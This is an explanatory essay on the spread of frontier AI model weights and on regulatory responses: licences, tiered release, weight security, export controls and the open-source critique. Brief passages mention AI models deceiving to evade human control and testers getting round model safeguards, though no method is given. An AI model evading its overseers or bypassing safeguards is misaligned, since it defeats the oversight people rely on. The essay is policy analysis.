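# The Proliferation Problem in Frontier AI Regulation

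## What the proliferation problem is and how the 2023 paper argues for it

The proliferation problem is the difficulty of keeping the most capable AI models under legal control once they exist. A trained model is a computer file. Its developer can publish the file, a thief can copy it, or another developer can build an equally capable model, and after that neither the first developer nor a regulator decides who uses it. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) describes this as one of three challenges that distinguish regulating advanced AI from regulating most other software.

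Their white paper is dated 6 July 2023 on OpenAI's web page for it, *Frontier AI regulation* (2023). The 24 authors came from AI companies (including Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Microsoft), universities such as Toronto and Harvard, and policy institutes such as the Centre for the Governance of AI. They state on the first page that authorship does not imply agreement with every claim or endorsement by anyone's employer. Three of them, Anderljung, Schuett and Trager, wrote a short summary under the same title, *Frontier AI Regulation*. In it they admit that readers may suspect a bias towards the companies' interests, and they call that suspicion healthy. The suspicion is especially relevant to proliferation, because companies that sell access to their models could gain from limits on rivals who give theirs away.

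Anderljung and colleagues define a frontier AI model as a highly capable foundation model that could have dangerous capabilities sufficient to pose severe risks to public safety. A foundation model, such as a large language model, is trained on broad data and can be adapted to many tasks. The dangerous capabilities include enabling a non-expert to make a new biological or chemical weapon, mounting catastrophic cyberattacks, and evading human control by deception. The definition includes models that are not known to have such capabilities because nobody can reliably predict what a new model will be able to do, and Anderljung and colleagues want precautions to begin before anyone has found a dangerous capability. They suggest using the amount of computation in training as a rough first way to identify frontier models, and mention a threshold of 10^26 arithmetic operations, perhaps more than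 any developer had used by then. They exclude narrow systems, such as one that only searches for toxic molecules, because they think more targeted laws suit those better.

The part of a model that gets out is usually its weights, the numbers that it acquires in training and uses to turn an input into an output. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review that more than 100 experts helped to produce, calls a model open-weight if anyone can download its weights. Anyone who has the weights can run the model on their own or rented computers, study it, and alter it by further training (fine-tuning). The developer of a closed model keeps the weights. Users send requests to the developer's computers through an app or an API (an interface for other software) and get back only the answers, so the developer can watch for abuse, filter requests and ban accounts.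 Anderljung and colleagues use "open-source" for any model that a developer puts online for free, even under a restrictive licence, but "open-weight" is more exact because most such models come without their training code or data.

### The argument

The other two challenges in the white paper contribute to the proliferation problem. The unexpected capabilities problem is that new abilities can appear suddenly as models grow, or be missed in testing and discovered only after release. The deployment safety problem is that developers cannot reliably make a model behave as they intend or refuse harmful requests, since users keep finding ways round the safeguards.

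The argument about proliferation starts from cost. In 2023 the most advanced models cost tens of millions of dollars to create but far less to run. Many more people can therefore afford to misuse such a model than could afford to make one.

A calculation with invented but plausible figures, purely illustrative, gives an idea of the gap. Suppose that training costs $50 million, and that running one copy takes a hired server with eight specialised processors at $4 per processor per hour. (The price is about right for the time: Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues (2023), in *Alpaca*, put three hours on eight such processors at under $100.) Then:

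- one month of running = 8 processors × 720 hours × $4 = $23,040
- training ÷ one month of running = $50,000,000 ÷ $23,040 ≈ 2,170

The cost of one training run would keep about 2,170 of these servers running for a month. More generally, if training a model costs T and running it long enough to be useful costs r, then anyone with a budget between r and T can afford to misuse the model but not to build it. This comparison covers only computing. A real attack may also need skill, materials and a laboratory, which may be much harder to get than a server. On the other hand, training has become more expensive since then. Bengio and colleagues put the cost of developing a leading model at hundreds of millions of dollars.

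A closed model is also cheap to use, but its developer controls access to the weights. The gap between the costs of developing and using a model becomes a problem of control only when people can obtain the model, or an equally capable one, without going through the developer. Anderljung and colleagues describe three ways this could happen.

Open release is the simplest way for a model to proliferate. Anyone with an internet connection can copy the weights, and anyone with suitable hardware can use them. In 2023 developers commonly released advanced models this way, and the law seldom regulated the practice.

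Reproduction means that another developer builds a model that performs at least as well as an existing one, without copying its files. Anderljung and colleagues say that others commonly match or improve on a newly announced result within one to two years, even when the original is available only through an API. They explain that many of the best models use simple algorithms and freely available data, so the technical barriers are often low. Money remains a barrier, because reproducing a model by training it from scratch costs an amount of the same order as T, at least until cheaper methods are developed.

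Models can also proliferate through theft. *Frontier AI Regulation* argues that attackers ranging from lone criminals to states have broken into comparably valuable digital assets, and predicts that attempts to steal models will grow more sophisticated as models become more useful and harder to make. Weights can be stolen before a model is released, since they exist and are valuable from the time of training. The paper relies on this analogy with other digital assets and gives no cases of model theft. According to Bengio and colleagues, there was still no publicly confirmed case of weight theft by December 2025. They nonetheless cite research suggesting that AI data centres may be unable to withstand the best-resourced attackers, and they note other break-ins at leading AI companies, including one into Microsoft's email systems.

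A developer cannot update, monitor or switch off a copy of a model that sits on someone else's machine. This matters because the white paper, in section 4.4, advises developers to keep testing a model after release, to tighten its safeguards if it turns out more dangerous than expected, and to keep the ability to withdraw it at short notice. According to a footnote, such changes may be possible only if the model has not yet proliferated, for instance because people reach it through an API. The paper gives this as a key reason for releasing a model in stages or through controlled access. Bengio and colleagues agree that there is no way to withdraw every copy of published weights, but they add that hosting sites such as GitHub and Hugging Face can take a model down, which is a significant barrier to casual misusers, though not to determined ones.

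This matters more because developers often do not know at the outset which models to hold back. Users of early language models discovered that asking a model to reason step by step made it markedly better at some problems, and years after OpenAI released GPT-3, one user found a nonsense string that made it malfunction. People can also add to a model's abilities by fine-tuning it or connecting it to tools. So a developer may not learn that a model should have been contained until others have published, reproduced or stolen it, as Anderljung and colleagues note in another footnote. An openly released model may even start below any sensible threshold of concern and cross it when somebody else trains it further.

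Many AI rules, existing or proposed in 2023, applied to the setting in which someone uses a model, such as policing or critical infrastructure. These rules work on users a regulator can find and fine, such as hospitals, banks and power companies. Criminals, terrorists and hostile governments do not answer to a sector regulator, and once they have a dangerous model, a rule about its use comes too late. The paper therefore concludes that regulation must act before release, and also during development, because a model could be stolen before it is released. Its proposals go as far as government licences for both stages. The argument is strong for open release and theft, where the outcome depends on what one developer does with one set of weights. It is weaker for reproduction, because a rule that binds the first developer can at most delay a second one elsewhere from building an equally capable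 model.

### The five cases

To show that models do spread, Anderljung and colleagues tabulate five examples. The times below are theirs; the column of routes is an addition.

| Original | What followed | Time | Route |
|---|---|---|---|
| StyleGAN (NVIDIA) | Public use of the released model | Immediate | Open release |
| AlphaFold 2 (DeepMind) | OpenFold, by a group of researchers | About 2 years | Reproduction |
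| GPT-3 (OpenAI) | Gopher, by DeepMind | About 7 months | Reproduction |
| LLaMA (Meta) | Weights posted on public websites | About 1 week | Leak |
| ChatGPT (OpenAI) | Alpaca, by Stanford researchers | About 3 months | Imitation of a model's outputs |

The times are hard to compare because they measure different things. NVIDIA described StyleGAN, which generates photorealistic faces, in December 2018 and released it in February 2019. Its "immediate" time means little more than that people can download a file as soon as it is online. Fake social media accounts with StyleGAN faces were discovered later in 2019. AlphaFold 2, which predicts the structure of proteins, took two years to reproduce. The reproduction, OpenFold, needed much less training data and ran faster than the original. It is a fair example of outsiders catching up and then releasing the result for free. But StyleGAN and AlphaFold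 2 each do one narrow job, and neither would count as a frontier AI model under the paper's definition.

The gap between GPT-3 and Gopher depends on which date one uses for Gopher. OpenAI announced the language model GPT-3 in May 2020, and DeepMind announced Gopher, which beat it on a wide range of tests, 19 months later, in December 2021, with the paper *Scaling Language Models* (2021). Anderljung and colleagues get seven months by counting to December 2020, when DeepMind seems to have developed Gopher, judging by its model card (a fact sheet that developers publish with a model). The earlier date is better for judging how fast a rival can catch up, and they are open about having used it. In this case, though, an ability spread to one more wealthy laboratory, not to the criminals and hostile states in the argument.

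LLaMA comes much closer. Meta announced this family of language models in February 2023 and gave the weights only to researchers whose applications it had individually approved. Someone then posted a download link on the message board 4chan, as CyberScoop reported, and copies soon circulated as torrents, files that users pass directly to one another. It was the first time that a major technology firm's proprietary AI model had leaked to the public, according to Vice's *Facebook's Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online*. Meta did not deny the leak and defended its policy of sharing with researchers. It also appeared to be sending takedown requests, and at least one copy on GitHub went offline, but the torrents did not depend on GitHub. A general-purpose model had leaked from a vetted release within a week, permanently and against the developer's terms. The case supports the claims about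 speed and irreversibility better than any other in the table. It is not evidence of harm, since nobody thought LLaMA dangerous enough to threaten public safety.

Taori and colleagues built Alpaca by fine-tuning the smallest LLaMA model on 52,000 example instructions and answers from text-davinci-003, an OpenAI model related to ChatGPT. Training one model on the outputs of a stronger one is called distillation. Collecting the examples cost under $500, and fine-tuning cost under $100. In a blind comparison, the five student authors preferred Alpaca's answers 90 times and text-davinci-003's 89 times. The total of under $600 excludes what Meta had spent on training LLaMA, so the low price depended on Meta's earlier release of that model. The team soon took down its public demonstration, citing hosting costs and inadequate content filters, but the data and the training recipe stayed online.

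A near tie in a small test of everyday requests is also weak evidence of equal ability. Anderljung and colleagues concede in a footnote that the method appears to fall short of the larger model, citing *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues, 2023). Gudibande and colleagues trained a series of models to imitate ChatGPT. Crowd workers rated about 70 per cent of the imitations' answers as equal to ChatGPT's or better. On standard tests of knowledge and coding, however, broad imitation closed little or none of the gap. Starting from a stronger model helped, but adding more imitation data did not. The imitations had picked up ChatGPT's confident style without its accuracy. They did come close to ChatGPT on a single kind of factual question when trained on some 6,000 examples of that kind. This result may be more troubling for proliferation, because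 someone with a harmful purpose may need only one skill, though answering questions about Wikipedia topics is very different from designing a weapon.

All five examples are cases in which something did spread. Anderljung and colleagues say that they are "not necessarily typical" and that some may be harmless or beneficial, but they also describe a "consistent history" of proliferation, which five selected cases cannot establish. Estimating a rate would require counting the models that did not spread as well. Later retellings can strengthen the impression of consistent proliferation. *AI governance challenges part 3*, from the think tank Centre for Future Generations (CFG), reuses StyleGAN, LLaMA and Alpaca and describes spread within days, weeks or months. It covers only open release and theft, so it omits AlphaFold 2 and the two-year figure.

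### When the argument applies

Anderljung and colleagues accept that there is no need to contain a model that cannot do serious harm, however fast it could spread. In their view, no broadly capable model up to 2023 appeared to have sufficiently dangerous capabilities. They also call open release potentially an important public good, which lowers costs and lets academics study large models and hold developers to account. They were concerned instead about the next generations of models. By 2025, Bengio and colleagues report, several companies had released new models with extra safeguards because tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. Failing to rule out a danger is weaker evidence than finding one, but the word "could" in the 2023 definition was meant to cover this kind of uncertainty.

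Anderljung and colleagues would also call a capability dangerous only if access to the model significantly increases the risk compared with what was attainable without it. If instructions for a weapon are easy to find, a model that repeats them adds little risk. Bengio and colleagues call this added risk marginal risk, and warn that a series of releases can each seem acceptable when judged by it, yet add up to a large increase in total risk. This happens because every model that spreads becomes part of what people can already get, which makes the next one look less dangerous. Marginal risk also depends on defences. A model that can design a pathogen is less useful to an attacker if companies that make DNA to order screen for dangerous sequences, which Anderljung and colleagues recommend alongside regulation of the models themselves.

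## The case for licences, release rules and protected weights

Fines and other penalties cannot bring back weights that are already public. This limits the ordinary enforcement that Anderljung and colleagues consider, in which an authority names offenders, fines them or bars them from the market. They also see some use in voluntary certification, but certification leaves the decision to release with the developer.

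### Licences

A deployment licence is government permission to release a model widely. To get and keep one, a developer would have to show that the model meets safety standards, much as a drug company has to test a medicine before selling it. Anderljung and Korinek, who co-wrote the white paper, went further in a January 2024 article for Lawfare, a law and security site. For the riskiest systems they favoured a "safety case", in which the company argues to the regulator, with evidence, that the risks are acceptable. They thought the regulator should not have to prove a model unsafe, because the companies have far more technical expertise.

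Such a licence can stop an open release by any developer within the regulator's reach, but Anderljung and colleagues think it may be inadequate alone, for three reasons. A model could be stolen before anyone has applied for a licence. Developers try models out on hired testers and use them inside the company before release, so it is hard to say when deployment begins. And a company may never release a model, but use it to develop intellectual property that it sells by other means.

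The paper's answer is a development licence, which a company would need before training a model. The company might have to show that its security could prevent theft, keep a register of safety incidents and assess the risks before each training run. Governments license research less often than products, but the paper cites two American precedents. An experimental aircraft needs a special certificate before test flights and must fly under restrictions. Under the Federal Select Agent Program, most people who hold certain dangerous pathogens or toxins must register with the government, follow handling rules, pass security checks and allow inspections. Pathogens are the closer comparison, because a thief could grow more from a small sample, much as a thief could copy a stolen model.

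A development licence also affects reproduction, because a second company in the same country would need one too, although a laboratory abroad would not. Anderljung and colleagues worry that developers might move to countries with laxer rules, and suggest applying the rules to any model available in a country, since companies want to keep their customers there. That gives a regulator leverage over a company selling a paid service, but much less over a developer who gives weights away.

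The paper recommends licensing only for the highest-risk activities, where there is evidence of possible large-scale harm and milder measures look inadequate. Its authors thought licensing the models of 2023 could burden developers out of proportion to the risk, and they wanted governments to subsidise smaller companies' compliance costs. As evidence of public support, they cite a January 2022 poll in which 52 per cent favoured a regulator that approves certain AI systems in advance, and a later survey that found 70 per cent in favour.

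A developer has to know whether it needs a licence before training starts, when there is no model to test. Companies do plan their computing in advance, however, so the paper suggests a compute threshold, for example 10^26 operations (FLOP). This is simple and objective, and it would spare universities and small companies, since a training run of that size would have cost roughly $100 million or more. But as algorithms improve, the same amount of computing produces more capable models, so stronger models fall below a fixed threshold every year. Anderljung and colleagues suggest a threshold that falls by formula as models improve on standard tests, much as American law adjusts sums of money for inflation.

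They give no formula, but a simple one shows the effect. If algorithms become g times as efficient each year, a threshold that starts at C would have to fall to C ÷ g^t after t years to catch models of the same ability. With g = 3, a figure chosen only for illustration:

- after one year: 10^26 ÷ 3 ≈ 3.3 × 10^25
- after three years: 10^26 ÷ 27 ≈ 3.7 × 10^24

A falling threshold keeps up with the danger, but it gradually covers smaller developers that were originally exempt. The paper tentatively suggests minimal requirements for open release at one or two orders of magnitude below the threshold (here, 10^25 or 10^24 operations), because someone else could train an open model past it.

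### Release rules

To grant licences, a regulator needs standards. Anderljung and colleagues offer a scheme with four tiers of assessed risk. The examples below are shortened versions of theirs.

| Assessed risk | Example | What the developer may do |
|---|---|---|
| No severe risk | A chatbot that answers school-level biology questions | Release it without extra restrictions |
| None found, but notable uncertainty | An assistant that reads scientific literature as well as a person but has no new insights | Release it, keep the weights from high-risk parties and monitor closely, for example for 12 months |
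| Severe risks, but some safe uses | An assistant that helps create vaccines but could also predict pathogens that escape them | Release it with strong safeguards, such as identity checks and limits on fine-tuning |
| Severe risks that safeguards cannot reliably contain | An assistant that can design a pandemic pathogen and order its manufacture | Keep it back, guard the weights and consider deleting them |

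Suppose a company trains a science assistant. It summarises research well and shows no dangerous ability in tests, but the testers cannot tell what abilities further training might add. The model goes into the second tier, and the company offers it through an API. Every three months the company repeats a short version of the risk assessment. If a year passes without clear evidence of severe risk, the model can move to the first tier, and the company may publish the weights.

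But suppose that in the seventh month researchers publish a new fine-tuning method, and the next check shows that a model trained this way can predict which mutations would let a virus escape a vaccine. The assistant moves to the third tier. The company checks who its customers are, stops them from fine-tuning the model and gives only vetted laboratories access to the biology functions. If testers keep getting around these measures, the model belongs in the fourth tier and the company takes it offline. Further experiments might need a regulator's approval.

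None of these steps would have worked if the company had published the weights in the first month. The tiers do not explicitly cover open release, but in practice only the first tier allows it, because publishing the weights gives them to high-risk parties along with everyone else. Anderljung and colleagues accordingly use delaying open release as their example of how to keep the ability to roll a model back.

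They compare the delay with the practice of security researchers who keep a software flaw quiet until the maker has had time to issue a patch. The comparison holds for the waiting, but a patch repairs a known flaw, whereas a year without reports of danger doesn't show that a model is safe. Another developer may also catch up during that year, and if it publishes an equally capable model, the first company's caution will have delayed the release of such a model only until then.

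### Security for the weights

Neither a licence nor a tier is much use if somebody steals the file. The 2023 paper asks for "state-of-the-art" security and leaves the details to others. The think tank RAND supplied them a year later. Nevo, Lahav and colleagues (2024), in RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights*, defined five security levels by the attacker that each should be able to stop:

- SL1: an amateur with a few days and up to about $1,000
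- SL2: a professional hacker with several weeks and about $10,000
- SL3: a criminal syndicate or an insider, with months and about $1 million
- SL4: a routine operation by a leading state cyber agency, with a year and about $10 million
- SL5: a top-priority operation by one of the most capable states, with years and up to $1 billion

Nevo and colleagues recommended keeping all copies of the weights on a few closely monitored systems, letting fewer people access them, and hardening the software people use to access the model. They judged that no company could yet reach SL5, and that reaching it would require help from national security agencies.

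Some of this has since become practice. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it introduced stricter security that included a limit on how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights. The limit slows theft because the files are so large. If the weights take up one terabyte (a million megabytes) and the limit is one megabyte per second, copying them out takes a million seconds, or nearly 12 days, and somebody may notice in that time. Anthropic did not claim that these measures would stop the most capable states.

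This kind of security protects against theft but not against the other routes to proliferation. It would not have prevented the LLaMA leak, because Meta had sent the weights to approved researchers.

### What became of the proposals

Lawmakers in Europe and the United States have taken up the testing and security parts of this programme more readily than the licences. The European Union's AI Act (2024) presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses "systemic risk". Its developer must notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. Open models are exempt from some of the Act's paperwork unless they pose systemic risk. These duties began in August 2025, and the Act allowed the Commission to impose fines from August 2026. The Act does not require developers to get permission before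 releasing a model. The Commission can have a model withdrawn or recalled, but this has little effect once people have downloaded the weights.

California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Its main duties fall on developers with revenue above $500 million, who must publish how they assess catastrophic risks and secure unreleased weights, and must report serious incidents to the state. When a developer further trains another developer's model, the law counts the computing used to train the original towards the total, which partly closes the gap described in the 2023 paper. The law treats open and closed models alike and gives the state no power to block either.

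Anderljung and Korinek warned in January 2024 that if the Commerce Department learned that a dangerous model was about to be released without safeguards, it was unclear what the federal government could do. In January 2025, the Biden administration issued an export rule that would have required companies to get a licence before sending the weights of closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations to most countries. The rule did not cover open weights. The Trump administration announced the rule's withdrawal on 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to start complying.

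On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department did use the same body of export law against a model. It told Anthropic by letter that it needed a licence before giving any foreign national, including its own foreign staff, access to its new models Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Officials feared the models' hacking abilities. Rozenshtein (2026) recounts in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* that a tester had found a way round Fable's safeguards. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, said that this workaround could make a cyber weapon operable, while Anthropic said that it had exposed only a few minor flaws, which other public models could also find. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it shut off both models for everybody.

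The restriction lasted less than three weeks. According to Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026), the government restored access to Mythos 5 for selected American companies and agencies on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June. By then, DW reported, Anthropic had agreed to look for and deal with security risks, and according to the law firm Steptoe, the department's AI laboratory had tested a new safety filter. *Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold* (2026), an article in Foreign Policy in Focus, gives a different but compatible reason for the reversal, that the restriction was hard to sustain while comparable capabilities were available elsewhere.

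Both models were closed, so the order did not keep any weights from spreading. It stopped people from using the models, and therefore from distilling them from their answers. Every legitimate user lost access, including people who wanted the models for defence. Steptoe also reports that around the same time, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol went first to about 20 organisations that the White House had approved. This was staged release much as the 2023 paper recommends, except that the list had no published criteria. An executive order of 2 June had asked companies to voluntarily submit models for testing 30 days before release.

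Lawyers doubted that export law covers remote use of a model. According to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, giving a foreign national the weights themselves is probably a "release" of technology, which the law can treat as an export. Answering a prompt is different, because the user never sees the weights. The department could reply that enough answers would let someone distil the model. But the export rules do not count giving a foreigner in the United States a finished program as an export of this kind, even though an expert could, with much work, reconstruct the source code from it. Rozenshtein also thinks export law fits weights best and doubts that it covers remote use. He notes that in January the House of Representatives passed a bill to cover remote access to controlled technology, which would hardly have been needed if existing law already did so. He concludes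 that Congress should create a framework with standards and a defined process.

The law controls open weights even less, because the export rules exempt software already widely available. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that controls can still help, but only if applied at the right chokepoints. According to an article in Just Security, export controls on open models would force developers to check the identity of everyone who downloads one, and would do little about misuse at home. A licence for publishing weights might also face a constitutional objection. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, finds it unclear whether weights count as speech, and would build free-speech protections into any licensing system as a precaution.

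### The position in 2026

The *Advanced AI Framework* (Anthropic, 2026), published in June, is one of the fullest recent versions of the case for control. Anthropic has an interest in the outcome, since it sells access to closed models and competes with developers who give theirs away. The framework proposes duties for developers that train models with more than 10^25 operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research and development. These developers would have to test for four dangers: biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. They would also have to protect the weights against outsiders and insiders, test their defences regularly and report any theft within 15 days.

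The framework also calls for a way to block or deter the release of models that pose significant catastrophic risks. In one option, a government agency could fine a developer, forbid it to release more models until it had corrected a violation, or in extreme cases restrict a model already in use. To prevent abuse, the agency might have to go to court, or be allowed to act only on listed violations and not on its own view of the risk. This is milder than the licences of 2023, because a developer could release a model without asking first. The difference may be small for a closed model, which an agency can still have switched off, but it could be decisive for an open one, because its weights can't be recalled once people have downloaded them.

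In July the debate turned to Chinese open models. According to an article in Lawfare, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that sanctions were "on the table", and Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and over 230 other companies and organisations signed a letter against broad restrictions. Some people accused Anthropic of wanting a ban to protect its business. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied in a statement that the company had never advocated one, and called open models without dangerous capabilities a public good. He argued that forbidding American businesses to use Chinese models would not stop the people likely to misuse them.

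Amodei asked for three other measures, which together address two of the routes of spread. The first is to keep advanced chips and chipmaking equipment from China, which would make it harder to build equally strong models there. The second is to act against industrial-scale distillation, which would close off a cheaper way to build them. By his account, distillation can bring Chinese developers to within a few months of the American frontier. The third is to require safety tests before release for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. He was especially worried about biology, where a model might help someone weaponise a virus quickly while vaccines and other defences take years. He conceded that testing would have to be global to be effective, and thought China might cooperate because it has the same interest in preventing biological attacks.

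The denial deserves some credit, because Anthropic opposed a ban on Chinese open models that would have helped it. However, the chip and distillation measures would hamper the same competitors. The same tests could also produce different results for open and closed models. Under the June framework, a violation includes a significant risk of catastrophe "even taking active safeguards into account". If users can strip the safeguards from an open model, it could fail a test that it would pass if offered only as a service. A developer too small to meet the framework's revenue or spending threshold could also publish a dangerous model without being covered, which fits poorly with the July call to test every sufficiently capable model.

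Some who don't sell closed models have reached similar positions. An article in Tech Policy Press calls a ban on open models a terrible idea but argues that their developers, like those of closed models, should have to reduce risks to acceptable levels. *Beyond the Binary*, a 2025 Centre for Future Generations report by Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, proposes tiered release, in which a model's openness depends on its assessed risk. The report, which they circulated again in February 2026, revives the 2023 scheme but focuses on open weights. Their later opinion piece, *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, adds technical safeguards and preparations by society at large, which would still help after a model had spread.

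Anthropic's own proposals had become weaker by the time they reached Congress. In October Politico published a draft bill that the company had been circulating there. According to Reuters' *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety bill to lawmakers, Politico reports* (2026), the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The harm would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that evades its developer's control. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court, and that no other agency could suspend a model. Outside evaluators would have 72 hours to warn the department of an imminent risk.

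Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, compares Anthropic's draft bill with the FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in July. Both would override state laws on frontier AI such as SB 53. But Anthropic's draft has no licensing or standards for evaluators, and it would require the court to weigh the harm of blocking a model without mentioning the harm of releasing it. Hashim credits the draft with good provisions on company security. Anthropic said the draft's wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and promised to revise it.

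The draft reverses the burden of proof that Anderljung and Korinek wanted in 2024 by requiring the government to show that a model is dangerous. The word "imminent" makes this especially hard for open weights. After a release, somebody still has to download the model, remove its safeguards and prepare an attack, which may take months. A court could well find the harm foreseeable but not yet imminent before release, which is the only time an order could keep the weights from spreading.

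## The case of open-source advocates against these controls

Four days after the white paper's date, Jeremy Howard, co-founder of the AI research and teaching group fast.ai, published a long reply, *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023). It began as a red-team review, a search for the proposal's weak points. Howard and later critics make four main objections: that controls on release concentrate power, that governments cannot enforce them, that the law should regulate the use of models and not their development, and that nobody has shown enough added risk to justify the controls.

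### Concentration of power

Howard starts from the premise that a company with a model's weights has an advantage over customers who can use the model only through a service. Since nobody can guarantee that a general-purpose tool will never do harm, Howard thinks a regulator that insists on safe models would have to confine almost everyone to the service. The few companies with full access could then use their models to build better ones faster than anyone else, which would widen the gap.

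This would make the weights more attractive to thieves. Howard expected frontier AI to end up with the rich and the unscrupulous. Rivals and criminals would try bribery, blackmail and hacking to get the weights, while large companies and most governments could pay the $100 million or so to build their own models. Others would seek influence inside the AI companies or on the licensing board, which he thought could become the most powerful body in the world.

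Howard's argument is in some tension with itself, because if weights leak as easily as he says, a few companies cannot keep them to themselves for long. But his point holds if leaks mostly reach people with money or criminal contacts, since law-abiding users would still have access only to the service.

Princeton computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan described more everyday harms in *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks*, a 2023 post on their blog, now called AI as Normal Technology. When thousands of apps run on one model, an attacker who finds a flaw in it can exploit them all. A model that many employers use to screen applicants may also reject the same person everywhere.

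Anderljung and colleagues list centralisation among the risks of their own proposal, along with abuse of government power and regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the industry it supervises. They suggest countering centralisation with powers to stop companies abusing a dominant position, and with public support for wide access to low-risk models. They suggest countering capture with independent experts, consultation with many interest groups, and a waiting period before regulators can work for the companies they supervised. They mainly ask questions about abuse by governments, such as where to place the authority and what checks it needs.

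These remedies deal with ordinary monopoly better than with Howard's point. Wide access to low-risk models leaves the gap at the top, where he thinks it matters. The Commerce Department's order to Anthropic in June 2026 showed that the questions about government power also need answers. However, open release would only narrow Howard's gap, since the largest companies would still have far more computing power to run and improve the same models.

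### Enforcement

A malicious developer can train a model without a licence. Kapoor and Narayanan argue that to catch one, governments would have to make data centres report customers who use a lot of computing. As training gets cheaper, governments would have to monitor smaller customers in more countries. Kapoor and Narayanan conclude that licensing would delay malicious developers by a few years at most.

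They gave the example of Falcon, then one of the most capable open language models, whose developer trained it on 384 Nvidia A100 processors for 60 days. They estimated the cost at less than $1 million, and gave a rental price of $1.44 to $4.10 per processor per hour. The sum is easy to redo:

- processor-hours = 384 × 60 × 24 = 552,960
- at the lowest price: 552,960 × $1.44 ≈ $0.80 million
- at the highest price: 552,960 × $4.10 ≈ $2.27 million

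The cost stays under $1 million only if the price is below about $1.81 an hour, near the bottom of the range. Kapoor and Narayanan note that bulk buyers generally pay less than the hourly rate, so their estimate is reasonable for a big customer. A buyer paying the top rate would have spent more than twice as much.

But Falcon was too small to need a licence under the 2023 proposal. Even if every A100 had run constantly at its rated maximum of 312 trillion operations per second, the total would have been about 6 × 10^23 operations, roughly 1/160 of the suggested threshold of 10^26. Howard also conceded that the best open models of July 2023 were not as good as GPT-4, which may have cost about $100 million to train. So Falcon shows that a second-rank model was cheap to train, but how long the delay lasts for a leading model depends on how fast costs fall.

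Kapoor and Narayanan's evidence on this comes from computer vision, where training a model to a given standard became 44 times cheaper between 2012 and 2019. At that rate, about 1.7-fold a year, a model that costs $100 million today would cost $1 million in about eight and a half years. If costs fell threefold each year, it would take a little over four. "A few years" is therefore a fair guess only if progress is fast. By May 2026 they had become more pessimistic about control. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, an essay for the Knight Institute, they wrote that nonproliferation could gain a few months at most.

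A delay can still be worth having if people use it to repair software or prepare vaccines. Anderljung and colleagues also acknowledge that their scheme relies on frontier models remaining expensive. If millions of people could afford to make one, they write, it might be better to put more effort into regulating use and protecting against dangerous uses. The two sides therefore disagree less about whether control will eventually fail than about how soon, and how much surveillance it would take in the meantime. Howard argued that only monitoring every computer would be enough, because gamers around the world could pool their graphics processors to train a model. That would follow if the aim were to stop all training for ever, but a rule meant to slow the few largest developers needs much less monitoring.

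### Use and development

Howard would regulate what people do with models. He argues that a model is a mathematical function that turns some numbers into others, and that it cannot hurt anyone until somebody uses it. Makers of computers and pens do not have to ensure that nobody uses their products to write a blackmail note, because the law punishes the blackmailer. He would set strict rules for risky applications such as medicine, and require people to disclose when they connect AI to sensitive infrastructure. He would also protect the infrastructure itself. For instance, if criminals could make a pathogen with a benchtop DNA printer, he would secure all the printers, which would be a big job but a smaller one than restricting the world's computers.

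He also objects to the word "proliferation". People usually call copying software installing or sharing it, whereas "proliferation" brings nuclear weapons to mind. His complaint about tone is fair, since the word makes copying seem dangerous before anyone has shown that a particular model is. The nuclear comparison is also misleading about how AI can be controlled. Kapoor and Narayanan point out that a bomb needs enriched uranium, which is hard to get, and that AI has no equivalent physical bottleneck. They prefer to compare AI to encryption. The American government restricted the export of encryption and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released encryption software. Court rulings and policy changes eventually ended the restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking and shopping.

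Encryption is a favourable example for the critics, however, because it mainly protects the people who use it. An AI model that can design a pathogen could endanger other people. The main weakness of regulating use is that criminals, terrorists and hostile states are the hardest users to regulate, as Anderljung and colleagues point out.

Howard's proposal to protect infrastructure is stronger, because a locked laboratory stops even people who ignore the law. It should work best where an attacker has to go through a few suppliers, as with made-to-order DNA. It is a weaker substitute for keeping a dangerous model out of circulation when the threat is hacking, because hackers have many more possible targets, including any hospital or power company with outdated software.

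### Evidence of added risk

Even if controls on release could work, their supporters would still have to show that open models make things worse. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani et al., 2024) provides a six-step framework for testing this, which measures the marginal risk of open models against both closed models and older technology such as web search. The steps are shown here with the example of a criminal gang that attacks hospitals.

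1. Specify the threat. The gang downloads an open-weight model, uses it to find flaws in hospital software, breaks in and demands a ransom.
2. Assess the existing risk. The gang could already use fuzzers, free programs that feed software huge numbers of odd inputs until something fails, or pay for a closed model.
3. Assess the existing defences. Hospitals install patches, and software makers run fuzzers on their own code and pay outsiders to report flaws.
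4. Look for evidence of marginal risk. Testers compare what the gang could do with the open model and without it.
5. Ask how hard the added risk is to defend against. Software makers can run the same model, but a small hospital may have nobody to install the patches.
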